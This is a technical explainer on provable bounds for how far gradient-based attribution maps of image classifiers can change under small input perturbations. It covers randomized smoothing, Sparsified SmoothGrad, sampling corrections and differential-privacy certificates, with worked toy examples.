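# Certified bounds on how far attribution maps can change under input perturbation

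## What a certificate for an attribution map promises

An attribution map gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for how strongly it influenced one prediction. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and people usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the image. Dozens of methods produce such maps. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey them in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every method has to make assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent.

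Some attribution maps inform further decisions. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) mentions a system that uses them to highlight signs of disease in photographs of the retina. Such a map should stay roughly the same when the photograph changes too little for anyone to see, but often it does not. A certificate is a proven limit on how far the map can change under any input change up to a stated size.

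One of the earliest attribution methods uses the gradient. Let S(x) be the score that the network gives to its predicted class for the input x. The method takes the derivative of S with respect to each feature, drops the sign, and divides by the total so that the scores sum to 1:

I_j(x) = |∂S/∂x_j| / Σ_i |∂S/∂x_i|

A toy model with two features shows the problem. Let S(x₁, x₂) = max(3x₁, 3x₂), and let the model output "yes" when S > 1. At the input (0.51, 0.50), only the first feature affects the maximum, so the map is (1, 0). At (0.50, 0.51), the map is (0, 1). The score is 1.53 and the output is "yes" at both points, but all the attribution has moved from the first feature to the second.

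Deep networks have many seams like the line x₁ = x₂. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed how this affects real maps. They took 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and searched for small perturbations that would change the map but not the label. Randomly moving each pixel up or down by 8 units of intensity was enough to reduce the average overlap between the 1,000 highest-scored pixels before and after to less than 30%, for all three attribution methods they tried. The perturbations they found by searching changed the maps far more. One moved the focus of the map from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, though the predicted label was still "trailer truck".

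Ghorbani and colleagues note that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed input. The two gradients differ because the network behaves differently at the two points. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient map cannot be attacked. A certificate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, attribution method and input, and it does not show whether the map was a good explanation.

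### The worst-case problem

Write m(x) for the map at x and s for some measure of similarity between two maps. The quantity of interest is the lowest similarity that any permitted perturbation δ can produce:

s*(x, ρ) = minimum of s(m(x), m(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Levine and colleagues use this form and measure similarity by top-k overlap, the number of features among the k highest-scored in both maps. Ghorbani and colleagues add the condition that the label stays the same. Dropping the condition enlarges the set of perturbations, so the minimum similarity cannot rise, and a bound proved without the condition also holds for label-preserving perturbations. A reasonable objection to the unconditional version is that perhaps the map should change when the model's output does. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the usual notion of attribution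 robustness largely ignores differences in the output, so the attribution method may be blamed for a weakness of the network.

Nobody can expect to compute s* exactly for a modern network, because the minimisation is non-convex. What one can do is trap it between two numbers. Suppose an attack finds a perturbation that brings the overlap down to 40%. The true minimum is then at most 40%, and a cleverer attack might push it lower. Suppose a proof shows that no permitted perturbation brings it below 25%. The true minimum is at least 25%, whatever attacks people invent later. The attack gives an upper limit on the minimum and the certificate gives a lower one. (For a distance between maps, where large is bad, the directions swap.)

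The gap between the two numbers can come from a weak attack or a loose proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish exact certification methods, which always determine whether a harmful perturbation exists, from conservative ones, which may fail to certify an input even when none exists. Certificates for attribution maps are mostly conservative. Levine and colleagues say their own appears loose at the larger perturbations they tested. In the extreme case, a certificate guarantees only that the overlap is at least zero, which is true of any two maps.

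An empirical defence provides evidence only from attacks. Typically it trains the model so that known attacks change the map less. Levine and colleagues also built one, adding a penalty for changes in the map during training, and overlap under attack rose above 80% on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They state that this model has no certificate. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) makes the same point about attribution-robust training in general, which does not establish how much an untried perturbation could change the map.

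Such defences may still be worth having. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) finds that a sufficiently large learning rate makes gradient maps less sensitive with almost no extra computation, whereas training with an explicit penalty on curvature took about four times as long. Its theorem concerns average curvature under idealised training conditions and does not limit how far the map for any given image can change. Cohen and colleagues recall that stronger attacks later broke many classifier defences that had looked sound, which is a reason for caution here.

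### The base map and the smoothed map

Most certificates apply to a smoothed map, not to the base map that the original method produces. To compute the smoothed map, the certifier adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of the input, applies the original method to each noisy copy, and averages the resulting maps.

Averaging helps because the noise is much larger than the perturbation. The noisy copies of x and of x + δ form two clouds of points that overlap almost entirely, so the two averages draw on almost the same points. In the toy model, the two inputs lie 0.014 apart. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each feature, their clouds share about 94% of their mass, so the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most about 0.056. (The next section gives the proof for Gaussian noise.) The smoothed map is (0.53, 0.47) at the first input and (0.47, 0.53)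 at the second.

The smoothed map is more stable, but (0.53, 0.47) is a different explanation from (1, 0). If a user is shown the base map, a certificate for the smoothed map doesn't apply to what they see. The definition that Levine and colleagues use takes the gradient of whichever class scores highest. When the network assigns a noisy copy to another class, that copy contributes the map for that other class, so the average can mix maps for the two classes.

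A base map can be certified directly. Levine and colleagues contrast their approach with one by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which works for networks built from linear pieces and finds a radius within which the gradient map does not change at all. In the toy model, this radius is the distance from (0.51, 0.50) to the seam, about 0.007, and the map can flip completely just outside it.

### What counts as similar

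The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal, as the same toy perturbation shows:

| Measure | Base map: (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) | Smoothed map: (0.53, 0.47) becomes (0.47, 0.53) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Class of each feature (top half or not) | both features switch | abstention on both, at a 75% threshold |
| ℓ2 distance | 1.41 | 0.08 |
| Angle | 90° | 6.4° |

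Smoothing has nearly removed the change in distance and angle but has not reduced the change in ranking. When two scores are almost equal, a tiny change can swap their order, so a certificate for top-k overlap needs a clear gap between the scores of high-ranked and low-ranked features. Levine and colleagues still defend overlap, arguing that people nearly always look at maps after normalisation, so the absolute size of a score means little.

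The second row follows Anani, Lorenz and colleagues' *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025). Their method labels a pixel important if it falls in the top share of the map for more than a set fraction of the noisy copies, and unimportant if it falls outside the top share for more than that same fraction. Otherwise it abstains. They criticise certificates that give one number for a whole image. Such a number doesn't show which pixels are stable, and a few unstable pixels can lower it.

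Distance and angle use the scores themselves. The angle ignores the overall scale of a map, and authors usually report its cosine, which is 1 for two maps that point in the same direction. Many experiments also report Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of features keep their order. Its definition is worth checking before comparing values, because the formula printed in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) counts a pair only if the lower-numbered feature has the higher score in both maps, so two identical maps can have a correlation below 1.

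### Radius and confidence

A radius means little without its norm and units. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. Cohen and colleagues note that, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full range of 255 intensity levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Shifting every colour value of a 224 × 224 image by 8 levels gives an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.03 but an ℓ2 norm of about 12, because the image has 150,528 values. A certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore does not cover that shift. Units can also vary within a single paper. Levine and colleagues measure perturbations on a 0-to-1 scale for ImageNet and in standard deviations of pixel intensity for MNIST.

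No one can compute the average over all possible noise exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from a finite sample and allows for the error. The resulting guarantee holds with a stated confidence, say 95%. This leaves up to a 5% chance that the noise sample is unrepresentative and the bound may fail. Otherwise, the bound covers every perturbation in the ball. If a certifier processes 1,000 images separately at 95% confidence, as many as 50 failures would be unsurprising. The bound of Levine and colleagues compares an estimated map at the observed input with the exact average at the perturbed input, so it leaves out the error a user adds by computing the second map from a finite sample.

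### The label and the map need separate protection

A model whose predictions resist attack can still have unstable maps. In the toy model, no perturbation of (0.51, 0.50) shorter than 0.24 can change the answer from "yes", but one slightly longer than 0.007 can overturn the base map. A perfect certificate for the label would therefore be useless for the map at nearly all of the radii it covers.

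Levine and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST with two networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially for classification, on images perturbed to fool the classifier. They attacked the gradient maps of both with perturbations of up to 10 standard deviations in ℓ2 norm, then measured how much the top quarter of pixels overlapped before and after the attack. The overlap was 58.5% for the adversarially trained network and 57.3% for the ordinary one. Two unrelated maps would overlap by about 25% by chance, so both maps partly survived the attack, but adversarial training made almost no difference.

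That result does not fully generalise. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) ran a similar comparison with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Under attack, adversarial training for classification raised top-100 overlap on MNIST from 46.61% to 62.56%, and top-1000 overlap on a set of flower photographs from 8.12% to 55.87%. The two papers differ in attribution method, attack and training procedure, and it is hard to say which of these explains their different results.

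Chen and colleagues explain why adversarial training for classification can be of little benefit to an attribution map. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the total change in the function they explain. Training against attacks on the prediction limits the change in the loss, so it limits only the sum of the attributions. If one pixel's attribution changes by +5 and another's by −5, the changes cancel out and the training does not penalize them. Such training may therefore help the map a lot or hardly at all, and it does not provide a bound in either case.

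A stable attribution map does not guarantee a stable label either. A linear model has the same gradient map at every input, but its label flips when the input crosses the decision boundary. The label needs its own certificate, such as the one Cohen and colleagues derive from a vote over the network's predictions on the noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class has at least a share p_A of the votes, and every other class has at most p_B, then the winner stays the same within an ℓ2 radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This certificate applies to the class chosen by the vote, which may differ from the network's prediction on the clean image. The map and label guarantees hold together within the smaller of their two radii, with a probability of failure of at most the sum of their two failure probabilities.

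### Reading a claimed certificate

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. A claimed certificate calls for a few questions of its own:

1. Does the bound apply to the map that users will see, or to a smoothed or sparsified version of it?
2. Which similarity measure does it bound, and what would two unrelated maps score? For top-k overlap among n features, chance alone gives about k/n.
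3. What are the norm and the radius, and on what pixel scale?
4. Is the number a proven bound or the result of an attack? If the authors report both, how far apart are they?
5. Is the guarantee certain? If it rests on sampling, does the confidence apply to each image or to the whole test set?
6. Is there a separate certificate for the label, and for which classifier?
7. Who controls the model? The bound assumes a fixed model, and someone who can retrain it to alter its maps is outside the guarantee.

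## Certifying the overlap of top-ranked features with Gaussian noise

Anani and colleagues credit Levine, Singla and Feizi with the first guarantee of this kind, a lower bound on top-k overlap that holds for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most ρ. The attribution scores must lie between 0 and 1, and the certifier must be able to compute them for many noisy copies of the input. The proof does not depend on the network's architecture.

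The proof first bounds how far a single feature's averaged score can move. Comparing the bounds for two features shows when one must stay ranked above the other, and a counting argument turns these comparisons into a guaranteed overlap. The last step, allowing for sampling error, has a large effect on which attribution methods get a useful certificate.

### How far one averaged score can move

For a given feature, let h(z) be its score at an input z, and let h̄(x) be the average of h(x + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Suppose h̄(x) = p. The goal is to find how low h̄(x + δ) could be, using no information about h except p.

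Cohen and colleagues solve this problem for functions whose only outputs are 0 and 1. Their half-space lemma compares the density of the noisy copies of x, written μ_X, with the density of the noisy copies of x + δ, written μ_Y. The ratio of the two is

μ_Y(z) / μ_X(z) = exp(δᵀz/σ² + constant)

so it changes only as z moves in the direction of δ. The points where the ratio is at most some value t therefore form a half-space S, whose flat boundary lies at right angles to δ. Choose t so that S contains a share p of the noisy copies of x. The function that equals 1 on S and 0 elsewhere then has the required average at x.

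No function with average p at x has a lower average at x + δ than the function that equals 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. Suppose we change this function to 0 on a part of S that holds a share m of the noisy copies of x. To keep the average at p, we must change it to 1 on a part outside S that also holds a share m. The ratio is at most t inside S and greater than t outside it, so the part removed holds at most tm of the noisy copies of x + δ, while the part added holds more than tm. The change therefore raises the average at x + δ. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test for telling two distributions apart.

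It remains to work out the average at x + δ for this worst case. The half-space is the set of points z with δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p). For the noisy copies of x + δ, the quantity δᵀ(z − x) has the same spread as before but its mean is higher by ‖δ‖². This leaves a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of them inside S, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The mirror image of the argument gives the highest possible average, so

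Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) ≤ h̄(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ)

Attribution scores can also be fractions. Levine and colleagues handle this by replacing a score of, say, 0.7 with a random output that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The average stays the same, and the lemma also holds for random functions, so the bound applies to fractional scores too.

Equivalently, Φ⁻¹(h̄) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, meaning that its output changes by at most 1/σ times the size of the input change. Cohen and colleagues credit this general form to Levine and colleagues and to Salman and colleagues, who proved it independently in a different way. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses the same formula for classifiers and notes that it holds for any model architecture and any input. The formula also covers the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, because a perturbation's ℓ1 norm is never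 smaller than its ℓ2 norm.

With σ = 0.2 and a perturbation of size 0.03, an average of 0.50 must stay between 0.44 and 0.56, and an average of 0.95 must stay between 0.93 and 0.96. Any average can move by at most 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1. For the toy model in the previous section, with ‖δ‖ = 0.014 and σ = 0.1, the bound is 0.056, as given there.

### When one feature stays ahead of another

Suppose that two features have averages a and b at x, and a is the larger. In the worst case, one perturbation lowers a and raises b at the same time. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, each can move by at most ρ/σ. The leading feature therefore cannot fall behind if

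Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b) ≥ 2ρ/σ

Levine and colleagues define the floor function L(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − 2ρ/σ). A feature with average a is certain to stay ahead of any feature with average b if L(a) ≥ b.

Solving for ρ gives the pair a certified radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)). The label certificate of Cohen and colleagues has the same form, but there a and b are the vote shares of competing classes, so one class can gain votes only if others lose them. The rule for attribution scores holds even if the two scores are unrelated.

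In the toy model the rule is exact, because each base score switches between 0 and 1 at the line x₁ = x₂, which makes it the worst-case half-space function. The smoothed scores at (0.51, 0.50) are 0.528 and 0.472, so the certified radius is (0.1/2)(0.071 + 0.071) = 0.007. This is the distance from the point to the line, so no proof could certify a larger radius.

For other functions the rule can be very loose. Cohen and colleagues construct an example for classifiers that also applies to feature rankings. Let the input be a single number and σ be 1. Feature A scores 1 when the input lies outside the interval from −t to t, and feature B scores 1 when it lies inside. With t slightly below 0.67, A's average score under the noise is just above B's at the input 0. Moving the input in either direction pushes more of the noisy copies out of the interval, which widens A's lead, so no perturbation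 can reverse the order. But the certified radius is computed only from the two averages, both close to 0.5, and must hold for any functions with those averages. Choosing t to bring the averages closer together makes the radius arbitrarily small.

### From pairs of features to a guaranteed overlap

Rank the features by their averages at x, and let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the sorted averages. If the feature at rank i is certain to stay ahead of the feature at rank 2k − i + 1, then the features at ranks 1 to i all stay ahead of every feature at rank 2k − i + 1 or lower, because L is increasing.

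Now suppose that some perturbation within the radius left fewer than i features in common between the old top k and the new top k. At least k − i + 1 features in the new top k would then have old ranks of k + 1 or lower in the list. Only k − i features had old ranks from k + 1 to 2k − i, so at least one of these features must have had an old rank of 2k − i + 1 or lower in the list. All of the i leading features still rank ahead of that feature, so they are also in the new top k. They were in the old top k as well, so the two sets have at least i features in common, which contradicts the assumption.

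Levine and colleagues state a slightly different condition in their theorem. They define the certified overlap as the largest i ≤ k for which L(s_i) ≥ s_{2k−i}. When i = k, this compares the floor of a score with the score itself. Unless the score is exactly 0 or 1, its floor is below it, so the printed condition cannot certify that the whole top k survives. In their proof, they find a newcomer at rank 2k − i + 1 or lower, but then use only the weaker fact that its rank is beyond 2k − i. The proof therefore supports the sharper condition L(s_i) ≥ s_{2k−i+1}.

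The printed version is still valid and understates the overlap by at most one feature. If the sharper condition holds for i, then L(s_{i−1}) ≥ L(s_i) ≥ s_{2k−i+1}, which is the printed condition for i − 1. One feature is negligible when k is 30,000, as in the ImageNet experiments below, but it matters when a user wants the top five variables of a credit model.

An example with six features and k = 2 shows the difference. Let σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, so 2ρ/σ = 0.3.

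| Rank at x | Average score | Lowest possible at x + δ | Highest possible at x + δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The second feature cannot fall below 0.81 and the third cannot rise above 0.46, so the top two features must stay the same. The sharper condition confirms this, since L(0.85) = 0.77 exceeds the 0.40 at rank 3. The printed condition fails for i = 2 because it requires 0.77 to be at least 0.85. It holds for i = 1, where L(0.95) = 0.91 exceeds 0.40, so it certifies an overlap of one out of two. Both features are guaranteed to stay in the top two up to a radius of (0.2/2)(1.04 + 0.25) = 0.129, more than four times the radius in question.

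The formula also shows why a high overlap is hard to certify. Suppose k is a fifth of all features. To certify that half of the top k features remain in the top k, the certifier compares the score at the 10% mark of the ranking with the score at the 30% mark. To certify that 90% remain, it compares the scores at the 18% and 22% marks, which are usually much closer.

### The cost of a finite sample

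So far the averages have been exact. When the certifier estimates them from q noisy copies, Levine and colleagues bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality. For any one feature, the sampled average differs from the exact one by c or more with probability at most 2exp(−2qc²). For n features, the probability that any of them is off by that much is at most n times as large. Setting this equal to 1 − p, where p now stands for the desired confidence, gives

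c = √( ln(2n/(1 − p)) / 2q )

To be safe, the certifier subtracts c from the score of the leading feature and adds c to the score of the other. The floor function becomes

L̂(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z − c) − 2ρ/σ) − c

and the ranking conditions stay the same. If z − c is zero or negative, the certifier can prove nothing for that feature. Since all n estimates are within c of the truth at the same time with probability p, all the pairwise comparisons hold together at that confidence.

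For an ImageNet image with n = 150,528 values, c is 0.395 with 50 samples and 0.031 with 8,192 samples, at 95% confidence. For both sample counts, the table shows the lower bound for a sampled score of 0.8, first for a perturbation close to zero and then for 2ρ/σ = 0.3.

| Samples | c | Floor of 0.8, tiny perturbation | Floor of 0.8, 2ρ/σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.01 | below 0 |
| 8,192 | 0.031 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
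| exact average | 0 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

With 50 samples, the sampling correction alone removes nearly the whole score. A feature that scores 0.8 is then guaranteed to stay ahead only of features that score 0.01 or less, and at the larger perturbation it isn't guaranteed to stay ahead even of features that score 0. With 8,192 samples, the sampling correction and the perturbation weaken the guarantee by roughly similar amounts.

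The error c is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. Going from 6 features to 150,528 raises c by only about 70%. In the six-feature example, 60 samples would give c = 0.214 and L̂(0.85) = 0.31, which is below the 0.40 at rank 3. With 100 samples, L̂(0.85) would be 0.406, just high enough for the certificate to cover both features.

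Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of the same width whatever the average score. When the score in each noisy copy is either 0 or 1, the certifier can instead use an exact binomial interval, which is much narrower for averages near 0 or 1. For an average of 0.05 over 8,192 samples, with the same correction for 150,528 features, the binomial interval is less than half as wide. Someone implementing the certificate could probably get better numbers this way without new theory.

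The guarantee compares a sampled map with an exact one, so it suits a user who receives an image that someone may already have altered. If the alteration was no larger than ρ, the certificate ensures that the user's sampled map resembles the exact map of the unaltered image.

Comparing two sampled maps requires a wider margin, because the second sample can also contain errors. The worst-case average of the leading feature at x + δ must exceed that of the other feature by a further 2c. With 8,192 samples for each map, the extra margin is 0.062, and the probability of failure for a given x + δ rises from 5% to at most 10%.

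### Why plain SmoothGrad fails

SmoothGrad, a method by Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input to make the map easier to read. It needs changes before the certificate can apply, because it averages signed gradients, which can cancel and do not lie between 0 and 1. Levine and colleagues therefore take the gradient's absolute values for each copy and divide them by the largest, so that the top feature in each copy scores 1. They call this scaled SmoothGrad, and they treat Quadratic SmoothGrad, which averages squared gradients, in the same way.

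Both versions give vacuous bounds on ImageNet. The 50 samples that Smilkov and colleagues recommend are far too few, as the table shows, but the bounds remain poor even with 8,192 samples. For Quadratic SmoothGrad, the highest guaranteed overlap at any noise level was 0.00023, or about 7 features out of 30,000.

The scaling seems to be the cause. A few pixels in each copy have very large gradients, and dividing by the largest pushes almost all the other scores towards zero. A feature needs an average score of at least 2c, or 0.062, before the certificate can rank it above any other feature. Most features fall below this, and those that reach it are often too close in score to the features ranked next to them. Squaring makes the problem worse because it turns a score of 0.2 into 0.04.

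Sparsification solves the problem by discarding the size of the gradient. In each noisy copy, the certifier gives a score of 1 to the top share τ of the features and 0 to the rest:

g_i^[τ] = 1 if g_i is among the τn largest values, and 0 otherwise

The average over the copies, which Levine and colleagues call Sparsified SmoothGrad, is the fraction of noisy copies in which the feature ranks near the top. A feature that is consistently important scores close to 1 even if its gradient is tiny compared with the largest one. The scores now use the full range from 0 to 1, and the gaps between them can be larger than the sampling error. A score of 0.9 now means that the feature ranked near the top in 90% of the noisy copies. It does not show how strongly the feature influenced the prediction.

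A variant called Relaxed Sparsified SmoothGrad keeps some information about gradient sizes by adding a second parameter γ, smaller than τ. Features in the top fraction γ score 1, those outside the top fraction τ score 0, and those in between score their gradient divided by the gradient at the γ cutoff. With γ = 0, only the largest gradient scores 1, and the certificates are almost vacuous again. With γ = 0.01, they are nearly as good as with full sparsification. This supports the explanation above, because it shows that most of the improvement comes from capping the largest 1% of gradients rather than from setting the small ones to zero.

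### Choosing the settings in advance

Levine and colleagues also prove a result about single features that does not depend on the image. They define a feature's certified rank as the smallest r for which L̂ of its score is at least the score at rank r. After a perturbation, only the r − 1 features ranked higher can be ahead of it, so it stays in the top r.

They prove that if a feature's median rank over the noisy copies is at most τn, then its certified rank in the sparsified map is at most τn/L̂(½). Such a feature scores 1 in at least half of the copies, so its average is at least ½ and its floor is at least L̂(½). Every copy contains exactly τn ones, so the averages of all the features add up to τn, and fewer than τn/L̂(½) features can have an average above L̂(½).

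With unlimited samples and a perturbation much smaller than σ, L̂(½) approaches ½ and the certified rank is at most 2τn. Levine and colleagues suggest τ = k/(2n) for this case, so that any feature whose median rank is in the top k/2 stays in the top k. In a more realistic setting, with 8,192 samples, σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, L̂(½) is 0.32 and the limit rises to 3.1τn. If τ is 10%, a feature that is usually in the top 10% is then certified to stay in the top 31%. With 50 samples, L̂(½) is negative and the theorem gives no bound.

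The same counting gives a quick estimate of the overlap. Let k be 20% of the features and τ be 10%. The score at the 30% mark is at most 0.1/0.3, or one third, because every feature ranked above it scores at least as much. With the settings just given, a score of 0.512 has a floor of one third. So if the feature at the 10% mark scores at least 0.512, at least half of the top 20% will stay in the top 20%, whatever the rest of the map looks like.

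In the appendix, Levine and colleagues extend the theorem to any scheme that scores features by rank alone and never gives a better-ranked feature a lower score. They find that scores of 0 and 1 give the tightest limit of this form. A map with finer gradations might look better to a user, but its guarantee under this theorem would be weaker.

### Certificates on ImageNet and attacks on CIFAR-10

Levine and colleagues ran their ImageNet experiments on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with published weights. They computed certificates for 64 validation images, with k equal to 20% of the features and ρ = 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker with that budget could change one colour value by about 8 of its 255 levels if all other values stayed the same. Sparsified SmoothGrad gave non-vacuous guarantees that were much larger than those from scaled SmoothGrad.

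The reported guarantee is the level that 60% of the images reached, so the other 40% had weaker guarantees. Because the sample was small, the error bars run from the level that 48% reached to the level that 72% reached. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 20% here.

The attacks used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and a smaller network, ResNet-18. Each attack started from a random perturbation of the permitted size that didn't change the label. It then followed the gradient to lower the total score of the features originally in the top quarter, taking a smaller step whenever the label would have changed. It ran for 20 steps from each of up to five starting points. Because a map of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, Levine and colleagues attacked the relaxed version with τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01.

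Over 144 images, the relaxed map withstood the attacks significantly better than SmoothGrad did. It did about as well as Quadratic SmoothGrad with the same number of noisy copies, so the attack results alone are no reason to prefer it. Yet Quadratic SmoothGrad had practically no guarantee on ImageNet. The two experiments used different networks and images, but they suggest that a vacuous bound from this method is a poor indicator of how easily an attacker could change the map.

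At the larger perturbations in these tests, the measured overlap was well above the certified one. Part of the gap comes from the proof. When ρ equals σ, a feature with an exact average of 0.95 is certain to stay ahead only of features that score 0.36 or less, and when ρ is twice σ, only of those below 0.01. The proof also assumes that a single perturbation does the worst possible damage to every pair of features at once, which is unlikely in a real network. A larger σ would raise these score limits if the scores stayed the same, but heavier noise also hides the content the network relies on. Cohen and colleagues point out that more noise can be added to high-resolution images before the content that distinguishes the classes disappears.

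The attack probably also accounts for some of the gap. It took its gradients from a separately trained copy of the network with smooth activation functions, and it used only 512 noisy copies, while the maps it attacked averaged 8,192. It also had to keep the label unchanged, whereas the certificate covers perturbations that change it. A stronger attack might have found a lower overlap, so the experiment does not show how loose the certificate is.

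Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, separately tested Sparsified SmoothGrad with a VGG-16 network on VOC2007 photographs. They used at most 50 noisy copies, too few for the certificate to be useful once it includes the sampling correction. This also produces many ties, since an average of 50 zeros and ones can take only 51 values. When Liu and colleagues broke ties at random, as they say Levine and colleagues do, the highest-ranked pixels matched the labelled objects so poorly that they omitted results for k below 10 from their plot. Ties are unavoidable even with 8,192 copies, because there are 150,528 features and only 8,193 possible scores. The overlap proof holds for any order among tied features at x, but an implementation should fix a rule for ordering them.

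Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in attacks that can change every pixel a little, which the ℓ∞ norm measures. A perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of r can have an ℓ2 norm as large as r√n, so converting the Gaussian certificate to ℓ∞ divides its radius by √n. For a full-size ImageNet image, √n is 388, so a radius of 0.03 becomes less than 0.0001. Liu and colleagues replace the half-space lemma with a bound on the Rényi divergence between the two distributions of noisy maps, and choose the noise to suit the norm.

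## Certifying top-ranked features through differential privacy

Differential privacy began as a way to publish statistics about a database without exposing any single record. The publisher adds random noise, calibrated so that changing one record barely alters the probability of any published result. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the noise hides a small change to the pixels, the average of anything computed from the noisy image cannot change much. The paper's system, PixelDP, uses this to certify a classifier's label.

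Liu and colleagues applied the idea to attribution maps and claimed a guarantee for every ℓp norm, including ℓ∞, where the Gaussian certificate is weaker by a factor of √n. Their approach works for ℓ1 and ℓ2 once a few published formulas are corrected, but the ℓ∞ guarantee fails.

### From a private output to a stable average

Let A be a randomised procedure that takes an input x. It is differentially private, with parameters λ and ν, if every perturbation δ of size at most ρ and every set S of possible outputs satisfy

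P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^λ · P(A(x + δ) ∈ S) + ν

(Privacy researchers write ε and δ for λ and ν.) When λ and ν are both small, someone who sees only the output can hardly tell which of the two inputs produced it.

Now suppose that the output is a score between 0 and 1. Its average equals the area under the curve P(A(x) > t) as t runs from 0 to 1. The inequality holds at every t, so integrating both sides gives

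E[A(x)] ≤ e^λ · E[A(x + δ)] + ν

Lecuyer and colleagues prove this bound and use it twice. If the leading score has average a, it cannot fall below (a − ν)/e^λ. If its rival has average b, it cannot rise above e^λ·b + ν. The leader therefore stays ahead whenever

a > e^(2λ) · b + (1 + e^λ)ν

The rule is stated for class scores, but the argument works equally well for the scores of two pixels. The bound already includes the term ν, so ν does not add to the probability that the certificate fails. That probability comes only from estimating the averages with a finite number of noisy copies.

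With Gaussian noise, the simplest choice is λ = 0. Then ν is the largest shift in probability that the perturbation can cause, 2Φ(ρ/2σ) − 1. Averages of 0.6 and 0.3 keep their order as long as ν is below 0.15, which holds up to a radius of 0.38σ. The Gaussian rule in the previous section gives 0.39σ, so the privacy argument does not improve the bound here.

This approach is appealing because it is general. Any further computation on a private output stays private, provided that it does not use the original input again. This post-processing property allowed Lecuyer and colleagues to add noise to the input or after an early layer of the network and leave the later layers unchanged. Noise inside the network has to be scaled by how much the layers before it can amplify a change. They ran PixelDP on Google's Inception network for ImageNet, when other certified defences had only been evaluated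 on small networks.

For an attribution map, the network, the gradient computation and the ranking of pixels all count as post-processing. Some attribution methods also multiply the gradient by the input. These must use the noisy copy, because the guarantee does not apply if they use the clean image.

### Votes by rank

Liu and colleagues call their method Rényi-Robust-Smooth. It has four steps:

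1. Make T copies of the input and add independent noise to each.
2. Compute the base map of every copy, always for the same class.
3. Rank the pixels in each map and replace their scores by votes. The top pixel gets v₁, the next gets v₂, and so on. The votes never increase down the ranking, and they add up to 1.
4. Average the votes over the copies.

Sparsification is the special case in which the top fraction of pixels get equal votes and the rest get none. Liu and colleagues instead let the votes fall gradually along an S-shaped curve. They also assume the attacker leaves the predicted label unchanged, so the class can stay fixed.

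The method uses Laplace noise for ℓ1 perturbations, Gaussian noise for other norms up to ℓ2, and generalized normal noise for higher norms. The generalized normal density is proportional to exp(−|z/s|^b), where s sets the scale and b the shape. It gives Laplace noise at b = 1, Gaussian noise at b = 2, and nearly uniform noise when b is large. For ℓ∞, the method sets b near ln n, where n is the input dimension, because the ℓ_b norm is then at most about e times the ℓ∞ norm.

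To measure how much the noise hides, they replace λ and ν with the Rényi divergence. For two distributions P and Q and an order α > 1, it is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ_i P_i^α / Q_i^(α−1)

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous distributions. The unit is the nat, since the logarithm is natural. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches the more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence. Gaussian noise gives a particularly simple result: a perturbation of ℓ2 size ρ produces a divergence of αρ²/(2σ²), however many pixels there are.

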